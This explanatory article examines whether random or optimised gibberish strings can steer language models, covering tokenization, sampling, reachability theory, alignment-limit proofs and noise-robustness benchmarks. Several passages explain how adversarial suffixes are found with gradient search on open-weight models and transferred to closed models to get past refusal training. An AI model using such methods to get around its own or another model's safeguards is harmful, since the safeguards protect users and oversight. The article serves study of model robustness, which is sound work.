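# Can random or gibberish token strings steer language models?

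## Meaningless strings and what it would mean to steer a model with them

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Researchers and hobbyists have found strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader but change what a model produces. People sometimes conclude from these cases that gibberish can confuse a model, jam it or take control of it. These are separate claims that need separate evidence, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model processes text.

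### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its index number in the vocabulary, so the network receives numbers instead of letters. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes byte-pair encoding as the most common way of doing this. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) lays out how the method builds its vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single characters, merges the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often into a new symbol, replaces that pair throughout the text, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare or misspelt words are split into several. The notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, give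 the example "beeaaaach", which splits into known pieces beginning with "bee". In the extreme case, a word is split into characters or bytes, so the vocabulary covers practically anything a person can type.

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces how a model answers one question. A short instruction and the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* become a list of 29 index numbers, the largest of which is 104,807. The model replaces each number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 values learned in training, and passes the embeddings through its layers to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

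How the software picks that token matters a good deal for what follows. The network's raw output is a score u for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A setting called temperature, written τ, stretches or flattens the result:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

*Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". At τ = 1, the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At τ = 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95, and at τ = 10 the four are nearly equal. As τ approaches zero, the choice becomes greedy, meaning that the model always picks the most likely token and gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

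Most chat services instead draw the next token at random, according to the probabilities. With the toy numbers at τ = 1, two runs of the same prompt would begin with different words about two times in three. Since each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step, the answers can then diverge further. This difference between answers to the same unchanged prompt is called resampling variation. Anyone who adds gibberish to a prompt and gets a new answer has to rule out resampling variation before attributing the change to the gibberish.

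### Chat templates and refusal training

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, explains the conversion in its guide *Chat templates*. A chat template is a fixed layout that joins the messages and inserts special tokens to mark where each turn begins and who wrote it. The sequence usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Formats differ from model to model, even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. A string that a user types therefore usually has the system prompt somewhere before it and the marker that opens the model's turn after it, and a different template would surround the same string with different tokens.

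Refusals also come from training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of web text, and after this stage it will continue almost any text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin note that these collections include requests for illegal or immoral help paired with a polite refusal. In a further stage, developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust its weights to make the preferred response more probable. The model generalises from these examples to new requests.

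In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk on work he and his colleagues had published that summer, Kolter (2023) argued that this training hides the unwanted knowledge but leaves it in the model. His evidence was that he could get around the training, which shows that at least some of the knowledge survives. The training makes the tokens that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and no separate program inspects the request. Anything else in the input that lowers the probability of those tokens far enough can therefore, in principle, change the answer.

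### Why gibberish is an ordinary input

No step from tokenizer to output checks whether the text means anything. The network multiplies and adds embeddings in the same way for a sonnet and for random keystrokes. Zettlemoyer's lecture slides, *NLP and LMs*, define the task of a language model as assigning a probability to every string of words, and include "the the the" as an example. Nonsense gets a low probability, but the model still computes a complete set of probabilities for what comes next.

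Perplexity puts a number on how unlikely a text is according to a model. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ,

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, that is, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Predictable prose scores low and gibberish scores high. Because n counts tokens, scores from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare.

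Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, report that Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2 models have an average perplexity of 4.10 on prompts in ordinary language and 11.56 on random tokens. Elsewhere in the paper they compute perplexity as an average negative log-likelihood, so these figures are probably logarithms. If so, the actual perplexities are about 60 and about 105,000, and the second is worse than the 32,000 that guessing uniformly over LLaMA-2's vocabulary would give. Cherepanova and Zou also write that a model given a completely random string will typically decline and point out that the question makes no sense.

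There are a great many such strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

32,000²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹⁰

A machine that had tested a billion of these sequences every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷. Some sequences spell the same text, and a tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way, so a person typing can produce somewhat fewer of them. Hardly any of the sequences can have occurred in the training data. Many could have peculiar effects, but we can't infer from their number what fraction do.

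A string's origin matters more than its appearance. A random string is a sequence of tokens or characters drawn by chance, with no search for an effect on the model. An optimised string looks just as meaningless, but someone found it by searching for strings that raise the score of a chosen objective. The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). An under-trained token, or glitch token, is a vocabulary entry that appeared so rarely in training that the model handles it erratically. A planted trigger is a string that has a fixed effect because someone altered the training data to give it one.

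One harmless optimised string from Cherepanova and Zou begins ":::wiki henrainenska oktober!!!" and continues similarly for 20 tokens. The LLaMA-2 chat model responded to it with the sentence the researchers had chosen, "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." The string also contains "Road" and "Minnesota", so "meaningless" is a matter of degree.

### Three claims

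Suppose a user asks a chatbot to suggest a name for a bakery, at temperature zero, and gets "Golden Crust". Adding "vq7 ]] plim rrO" to the end of the request changes the answer to "The Morning Loaf", and adding different keyboard noise changes it to "Flour and Salt". Nobody could have predicted either name. This is *unpredictable change*, the weakest of the claims. It would be odd if it were false, since the output depends on the input and the noise is part of the input.

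*Broadband interference* means lower performance across many tasks, with no control over what the model produces instead. Suppose a user puts the same string before each of a hundred questions on different subjects. The model gives 112 when asked for 17 times 6, and comments on the message's formatting when asked for the French word for "dog". It answers 92 questions correctly without the string and 61 with it, and the wrong answers have nothing in common. Showing broadband interference requires comparing scores with and without the string over a range of tasks, because a model can get one sum wrong without the string too.

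*Targeted steering* means using a string to make a model produce an output, or a kind of output, that somebody specified before trying the string. For example, a user writes down "Buy turnips on Tuesday", then asks the model about the weather in Oslo with a string attached, and the model replies "Buy turnips on Tuesday." If the output didn't have to be specified in advance, anyone could try a few hundred strings, pick the most unusual reply, and claim that the string caused it.

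The target may be broader than an exact sentence. It could be any reply in French, or an answer where the model would otherwise refuse, which is what most attacks on safety training aim for. But a broader target is easier to hit by luck. About half of all strings might turn a "no" into a "yes" if the model was already about equally likely to say either, while a random string is very unlikely to produce a specific, unusual sentence.

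Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A model whose answers change with every stray character may still score as well as before on average. A string that ruins performance may not let anyone control the output. A steering string may work on one prompt without affecting the model's general competence.

### What "reliably" could mean

People who say that a string works reliably may mean different tests. The least demanding is to run the same string in the same prompt many times. In his talk, Kolter demonstrated a string live on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and warned the audience that it worked about half the time. Cherepanova and Zou set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness of sampling. Their results therefore show whether the target was the model's most likely output, but not how often it would appear at the settings of an ordinary chat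 service.

A string might also keep its effect when the rest of the prompt changes. Kolter's group searched for such strings by optimising a single string against many requests at once, and called the result universal in this sense. A universal string can still have only one effect. The turnip string, for example, may produce text about turnips after any question but be no use for producing text about anything else.

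A success rate over chosen targets measures the search more than any single string. Cherepanova and Zou took 800 target sentences from encyclopaedia articles, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic texts, and ran a fresh search for each one. Their success rate is the chance that the search finds a working string for a given sentence, not the chance that a particular string works. Press accounts of "magic strings" tend to confuse the two.

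Reliability can also mean that a string found on one model has the same effect on another, which researchers call transfer. Kolter reported that his strings did this "sometimes". A string can be reliable in any one of these senses and not in the others, so the claim that gibberish reliably controls language models can't be checked until someone specifies which sense is meant.

### Who can search for a string

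With 10⁹⁰ candidates, the odds of finding a useful string depend heavily on how much of the model the searcher can see. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish open-weight models, whose makers publish all the trained values so that anyone can run the model, from closed models, which the public can use only through a website or programming interface.

Someone with the weights can make an otherwise hopeless search feasible by computing gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of the target. A 20-token string over a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and one backward pass through the network gives a rough ranking of them all. Kolter stressed that the ranking is so rough that the searcher still has to run the model on the most promising replacements to see which ones help.

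Some services return output probabilities along with the text. A searcher can use these to tell whether a change to the string helps, even without gradients. If replacing one token raises the target's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the visible reply stays the same, but the searcher can see the improvement, keep the replacement and try another.

To someone who sees only text, the two strings in that example would look equally useless, because feedback arrives only when the reply itself changes. Typing gibberish into a chat window and reading the answer is the extreme case, since it involves no search, only one random string and one sample of the output. A text-only attacker can instead search on an open-weight model and hope that the resulting strings transfer to the target. Kolter's group did this by optimising strings on the open models Vicuna and LLaMA-2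 and then pasting them into ChatGPT.

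## What theory says about which outputs a string can reach

Access to a model helps a searcher only if there is a working string to find. The theoretical questions are whether a string with the wanted effect exists, whether someone can find it with a realistic amount of computing, and whether a string drawn at random is likely to have the effect. Such a string may exist but be too hard to find by searching or too rare to draw by chance.

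### Counting prompts and outputs

The simplest result requires no knowledge of how the model works. Take a vocabulary of V tokens, and keep everything around the string fixed, including the question and the chat template. There are Vⁿ strings of n tokens. With greedy decoding, each string leads to exactly one output, so all the n-token strings together can produce at most Vⁿ different outputs. If the targets are m tokens long, and m is larger than n, there are Vᵐ possible targets. The share of them that n-token strings can reach is at most

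Vⁿ / Vᵐ = V^(n−m)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20-token strings can reach at most one in 3 × 10²² of all 25-token targets, regardless of the training method.

The bound is a weak limit on plausible text, because nearly all 25-token sequences are gibberish. LLaMA-2's perplexity on ordinary prompts was probably about 60, which suggests very roughly 60ᵐ plausible texts of m tokens. The 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens outnumber these texts until m reaches about 50. Counting therefore doesn't rule out that every plausible text of up to about 50 tokens has a 20-token string that produces it. Such strings may still not exist, because a great many strings may all lead to the same request for clarification.

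The limit changes slightly when the model samples its output at random. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every string can trivially produce every output. A meaningful limit counts only targets that the model produces with probability at least q. Each string has at most 1/q such targets, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, so the total is at most Vⁿ/q. When q is one half, the limit doubles to 2Vⁿ.

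If the string can be longer than the target output, a counting argument doesn't rule out any target, and "Repeat after me" followed by the target will often get the model to output it. The claims worth testing are therefore about strings that are short or meaningless.

### Drawing blind and searching

If a share p of all strings has the wanted effect, someone who draws strings at random needs 1/p tries on average. The chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 63% after 1/p tries. If one string in a billion works, finding one takes about 32 years on average at one test per second.

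Random testing can put an upper limit on p. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, work out how many random inputs a tester needs in order to see every kind of output that isn't too rare. They sort the outputs into N categories, such as toxic and non-toxic. A category that comes up with probability p stays unseen in m draws with probability (1 − p)^m. To keep the chance of missing any such category below δ, the tester needs

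m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

draws, and at least N. With two categories, p at 1% and δ at 5%, this comes to 368 draws. With p at one in a million, it comes to about 3.7 million.

Cheng and colleagues call an output unreachable if it never appears in testing, but their guarantee doesn't cover outputs with probability below p under the tester's method of sampling inputs. A thousand failures with random strings suggest that fewer than about 0.3% of such strings work, but they don't show whether a search could find one that does.

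A search can take fewer than the 1/p tries expected from random drawing if it can detect near misses. Suppose that exactly one four-token string works, out of 32,000⁴ (about 10¹⁸) possible strings. If the loss, a score of how far the model is from producing the target, falls each time one of the four tokens is right, the search can find each token separately, in at most 4 × 32,000 = 128,000 tries in total. In real models, the effect of one token depends on its neighbours, so a search can get stuck on a string that no single replacement improves.

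### The reachable set

Control theory studies how to bring a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi et al., 2023) applies it to prompting. The imposed state x₀ is the text that the user cannot change, and the user places a control input u of at most k tokens in front of it. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model continue the combined text with y under greedy decoding. The reachable set R(x₀) contains all such outputs. A model is controllable if, for every imposed state, the reachable set contains every possible token sequence.

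The counting bound shows that no model can meet this standard with strings of limited length. Bhargava and colleagues therefore also define a weaker standard that they can test on a dataset of pairs (x₀, y). A model is k-ε controllable on the dataset if

Pr{ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) } ≤ ε

where Rᵏ is the set of outputs reachable with at most k tokens. In words, strings of up to k tokens fail for at most a share ε of the pairs. Gibberish counts as a valid input here. Bhargava and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis by Soatto and colleagues had left it out, on the grounds that nobody can predict the reachable set of a model that is operating so far from its training data.

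The reachability experiments tested whether a string could make the model produce a chosen next token after a Wikipedia passage. For strings of up to three tokens, the search tried every vocabulary entry, kept the best, and repeated the process to add another token in front of it. For strings of four to ten tokens, the experiments used GCG. Each GCG search ran for 34 rounds with 768 candidates per round, so it tested about 26,000 strings. The Falcon models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ strings of ten tokens.

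The search succeeded for 97.2% of pairs on Falcon-7b, 98.6% on Llama-7b and 97.0% on Falcon-40b when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage. This is the easiest target because models are trained to predict the next token. When the targets were the 75 tokens that the model considered most likely, the rates were between 85% and 89%. For targets drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, which Bhargava and colleagues tried only on Falcon-7b with 616 pairs, the rate fell to 46%. Among the targets that the search did reach, a token's original rank did not reliably predict how long a string it needed. Adding four or fewer tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

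These figures show that short strings can have strong effects and that a search can find them. They are lower limits, because a search can miss a string that works, and testing every string is practical only for k = 1. There are 10⁴⁸ strings for 65,536 targets, so a shortage of strings can't explain the failures. Later searches for strings that produce random target texts had low success, which suggests that producing a chosen sentence is much harder than producing a single token.

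### Limits inside the model

For a limit from the other side, Bhargava and colleagues turn to self-attention, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. A self-attention layer computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens it can see. Added tokens can pull this average in a new direction, but only so far. Bhargava and colleagues prove that k added tokens cannot produce a wanted output if, at any position i in the imposed text,

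‖Yᵢ⊥‖ > k · (e^α / gᵢ) · σ · M

The left side is the length of the component of the layer's original output that is perpendicular to the wanted output. On the right, M is the maximum length of an added token's vector, σ is the most the layer can stretch such a vector, gᵢ is the total attention weight of the imposed text before normalisation, and e^α is an upper limit on the weight of one added token. When the inequality holds, the imposed text moves the output further from the wanted direction than k added tokens can correct. The right side grows in proportion to k, so the condition rules out fewer outputs for longer strings.

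The result covers one layer, while a real model stacks many with other operations in between. The ceiling e^α also assumes the worst case, in which the vectors line up perfectly. If α were 20, the ceiling would be nearly 500 million, and the theorem would exclude almost nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the 54% of failures on Falcon-7b came from real limits or unsuccessful searches.

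Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reach a much more sweeping conclusion for an attacker who can feed the network any vectors at all, instead of tokens. They prove that softmax attention alone cannot always produce every output, but that the blocks of a modern transformer can. Such a block computes f(LN(x)) + x, where LN rescales the input to a limited length and f is whatever the layer does next. Because LN(x) is limited, f(LN(x)) never exceeds some size B. To obtain an output y, the attacker needs an x for which

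x = y − f(LN(x))

The right side is a continuous function that maps a sufficiently large ball of vectors into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such function leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the input the attacker needs. A stack of these blocks can then also produce every output. To demonstrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained.

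A typed string offers much less freedom. It has only V possible vectors at each position, and it does not change the vectors of the surrounding tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab write that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. For token strings, the counting bound proves that some targets cannot be reached whenever the target is longer than the string. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input can exist even when there is no efficient way to find it.

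### Long prompts and rare behaviours

An attacker may not care about the exact words of the output. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether a prompt can bring out a kind of behaviour that training has made rare. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

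P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. Once the model has read a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the bad part against the good one as

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad part therefore shifts the balance towards it. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and even a tiny α gives way quickly. To state the result, they score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ. They prove that there is a prompt of

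(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, five sentences are enough. With β at 20, two are. These values of β mark the ends of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for LLaMA models. Having the model write n answers and picking the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5.

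They tested the mechanism on the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. They then sampled text from the copy and gave it to the original model as a prompt. The original became disagreeable too once the prompt reached about the predicted length of three sentences. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

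The theorem requires more than a behaviour with non-zero probability, although people often summarise this work as a proof that a long enough prompt can elicit any such behaviour, and the abstract is worded in nearly that way. A model gives some probability to every sentence, but the definition of P₋ requires a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt, and one rare sentence isn't such a component. The gap between the two parts of the distribution must also persist however long the prompt becomes, although an appendix relaxes this to a gap that shrinks slowly. Any distribution can be split into two parts on paper, but if the parts are identical, β is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The Llama 2 experiment makes the assumptions plausible for a few broad traits, but the stand-in it uses may not resemble any real component of the model, and the score covers only the next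 sentence.

The theorem also offers little support for claims about gibberish, because its prompts are readable sentences in the style of the unwanted behaviour. Wolf and colleagues prove a version for prompts drawn at random from P₋, in which most sufficiently long prompts work. With their estimates for agreeableness, just over five sentences would succeed with 90% probability. By contrast, a string of tokens picked uniformly from the vocabulary is extremely unlikely under both parts, and there's no reason to expect the ratio to favour P₋. An optimised string might push the ratio far enough, but the theorem doesn't show that a meaningless string can do so.

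### Random noise can shift the average

If a random string has no target, one might expect its effects to cancel out over many draws. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, show why they often don't. They study changes that leave the meaning of a prompt intact, such as typing errors, invisible characters and a different layout. Let M(x) be some internal value that the model computes from a clean input x, and let δx be the random change. The average effect of the noise is

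E[ M(x + δx) − M(x) ]

which Zhou and colleagues call perturbation-induced bias. Because the network is nonlinear, this average can differ from zero even when the average of δx is zero. Take a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For an input of 0 it gives 0. If noise adds +1 or −1 with equal probability, the unit gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average output rises to 0.5.

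Noise therefore has two effects, a shift of the average and a spread around it. For m inputs, let C be the largest average shift in either direction and V the largest variance (here V no longer stands for the vocabulary). With probability at least 1 − φ, the noise moves the value on each of those inputs by no more than

C + √(Vm/φ)

Reducing the spread alone does not remove C. Zhou and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the shift, b, which replaces M(x) with M(x) − b. The estimate can be a constant or a linear function of the input, fitted to clean and noisy versions of the same prompts. Fitting the function requires access to the model's weights but not the right answers.

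They tried this on classification tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B, using 200 examples per task and 200 noisy versions of each example. The table gives averages for the input-dependent correction.

| Noise | Model | Accuracy lost to noise | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Layout | Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
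| Layout | Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Characters and typos | Llama | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Characters and typos | Olmo | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Characters and typos | Qwen | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The recovery supports the claim that much of the damage comes from a predictable shift, but the correction lowered accuracy on clean prompts in every row. The result for Llama with layout changes varied so much between tasks that its average means little. Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which noise did some harm, so the losses are larger than they would be on randomly chosen tasks. In a small trial on GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems, correcting an early layer recovered more than 60% of the loss, while correcting layer 32 made performance worse.

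Earlier theory had suggested that random changes would do little harm to networks with many internal dimensions, because a random direction rarely lines up with a sensitive one. Zhou and colleagues found that the internal features for each of their tasks varied mainly along four or five directions, which makes noise much more likely to hit a sensitive direction. They didn't test random strings added to a prompt. The argument about nonlinearity should apply there too, but the size of the shift would have to be measured separately.

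A systematic shift still isn't control, because the person adding the noise doesn't choose its direction, which depends on the input, the kind of noise and the model's weights. If typing errors make a model answer "yes" more often, someone who discovers this can exploit it to get a "yes", but they can't get a "no" by drawing more typing errors from the same source. In some of the experiments, noise moved the model towards the right answer. Trying many kinds of noise and keeping one that pushes in the desired direction would give some influence, but that is already a search, and it is limited to the shifts those kinds of noise cause. Because this kind of shift can produce broadband interference without targeted steering, an experimenter has to measure shift and spread separately from success on a target fixed in advance.

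## Experiments with random noise in the prompt

Noise in a prompt can shift a model's average behaviour and make it more variable, but theory does not predict the size of either effect. Several groups have measured both by adding typing errors, stray characters or filler to ordinary prompts and comparing the scores with those on clean prompts.

The position of the noise affects what such a comparison can show. Replacing letters can destroy information needed to answer the question, in which case a lower score reveals little about the model. Characters scattered between the letters leave the question recoverable but hard to read. A string placed before or after the question leaves it intact, so any drop in score must come from the string's effect on the model. Claims about gibberish are usually about strings of this last kind, pasted next to a normal request.

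*PromptRobust* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, combined changes to the structure and style of prompts. Its results are a poor guide to how random noise affects newer models, because it used adversarial prompts, which are altered to cause errors, and tested models that are long out of date.

### Noise between the letters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to stop candidates in online exams from pasting the questions into a chatbot. Their method inserts invisible Unicode characters, called variation selectors, after every visible character. The question looks normal on screen, but anyone who copies it also copies the hidden characters. With one noise character after each letter, the model receives the word "the" as six tokens. They inserted one, two or three noise characters after each visible character,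 drawn at random from the 256 variation selectors, and added none to the instructions before the question.

The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems solved in the GSM8K set. "Thinking" means the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Clean | 1 noise character per letter | 2 per letter | 3 per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
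| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The models' scores on clean prompts were almost equal and did not predict how they would differ under noise. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems when three quarters of the characters were noise, while Llama 3.1's score dropped sharply at even the lowest noise level. The pattern was similar on 100 programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese contest site. With three noise characters per letter, the score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and from 53.2 to 0.8 for Qwen3-30B with thinking.

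This method both breaks words into single letters, which models rarely see in training, and adds noise tokens. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave models problems without noise but with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B dropped only from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 93.6% to 88.3%. Small models dropped much more, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%. This suggests that in the large models, the added characters cause most of the collapse and splitting the words causes only a small part.

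Irregular noise reduced accuracy more than regular noise. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the same invisible character appeared throughout, but only 2.2% when the characters were drawn from all 256, which matches the results for three insertions per letter. Varying the number of insertions also reduced accuracy. Without thinking, the model solved 43.4% with exactly one noise character after each letter and 25.8% with zero, one or two at random, which is the same amount of noise on average.

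Noise also reduced accuracy more in longer texts. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background in front of each problem and then added noise to the whole text. The longest background lowered accuracy by only about one point on clean text, but it lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2% when the text had one noise character per letter.

Visible noise lowered scores more than invisible noise. Inserting one "A" after every character reduced Qwen3-30B's score to 3.2%, which was unexpectedly lower than its score with two. The tokenizer had been merging the inserted letter with its neighbours, so some of the original letters no longer appeared as separate tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared. Predicting it from the text would have required knowing how the tokenizer would split the characters.

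Much of the accuracy lost at one noise character per letter can be recovered. An instruction to remove the meaningless characters first raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy without thinking from 43.4% to 66.0%, and one worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. The models could still do the arithmetic and had mostly failed to read the question. At three noise characters per letter, neither step helped much, and no model scored above 8.5% with them.

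### Damaged words and padded questions

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested noise closer to what users produce by accident than a noise character after every letter. They took six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, and altered each question in several ways without changing the correct answer.

In the typing-error condition, each word has a 50% chance of being altered. In another condition, each character has a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten extra spaces. Padding leaves the question intact and puts five copies of a character at the beginning and five at the end. The table gives average accuracy over the six tests, in per cent, without worked examples in the prompt.

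| Model | Clean | Typing errors | Spaces inside the text | Padding: quotation marks | Padding: spaces | Padding: line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
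| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 |

Spaces inside the text lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, more than any other change. With spaces at the two ends of the prompt instead, the score was slightly higher than on clean prompts. Dropping common words such as "of" and "to" lowered the score by 4.6 points, typing errors by 4.3, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.2. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typing errors and less than one point to any padding.

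The smaller open-weight models reacted differently. Quotation marks around an intact question lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points and halved that of Llama 3.1 8B, although spaces and line breaks had fairly little effect on either model. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score even more, from 76.7% to 49.4%. Noise beside a question can therefore lower scores, but the large losses came from specific combinations of character and model.

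Romanou and colleagues checked whether the damaged questions still contained enough information to be answered. They had GPT-5, at a higher reasoning setting, review 2,400 examples with typing errors, dropped words, merged words or split words. It found five that could no longer be answered reliably. Human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Lost information therefore can't account for much of the drop in performance. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 failed on questions of a kind that it judged answerable at the higher setting. Extra spaces reduced Claude's performance the most, even though they remove no letters.

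Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The software counted an answer only if the model put its chosen letter inside specified tags. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, although blind guessing would give about 20 to 25% on most of these tests. The noise probably stopped the model from using the required format on many questions, including some it may have known the answer to. These formatting errors would still count as failures in an automated system, but they are different from errors in reasoning.

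The results on written answers were similar. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, changes to the words cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied split words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then failed to run even where its logic was right. Padding lowered the scores far less, to 30.7% for Qwen3-32B and 36.8% for Llama.

On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while damaged words cut it by 14.9 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points to the same padding. Qwen3-32B's score without noise is suspiciously low, since Zhuo and colleagues measured 95.6% for this model on the same problems. The setup in *Brittlebench* may have missed many correct answers even on clean prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the model doing the math worse.

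The largest loss Romanou and colleagues report, about 21%, is for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks. Their summary figures for each model use the most harmful change in each group, not the average. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the differences may be resampling variation. This should matter less for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero. They recalculated Claude's largest losses using different mixes of the six tests. For changes to the words, 95% of the results fell between 4.2 and 10.1 points, and for padding, 95% fell between 0.2 and 4.8.

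### Filler that improves reasoning

Meaningless text can raise a model's scores. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a long row of slashes between the system prompt and a mathematics problem. They tested six open-weight models on MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2024, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved without the slashes and the gain in percentage points from adding them.

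| Model | MATH-500, clean | Gain from slashes | AIME 2024, clean | Gain from slashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 | +2.0 | 14.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 | +2.3 | 23.1 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | +0.4 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 39.5 | +2.6 | 7.8 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 | +0.3 | 7.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.3 | +0.4 | 17.6 | +5.2 |

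All twelve comparisons show a gain, which would be surprising if the slashes had no effect. But the gains are small, averaging 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

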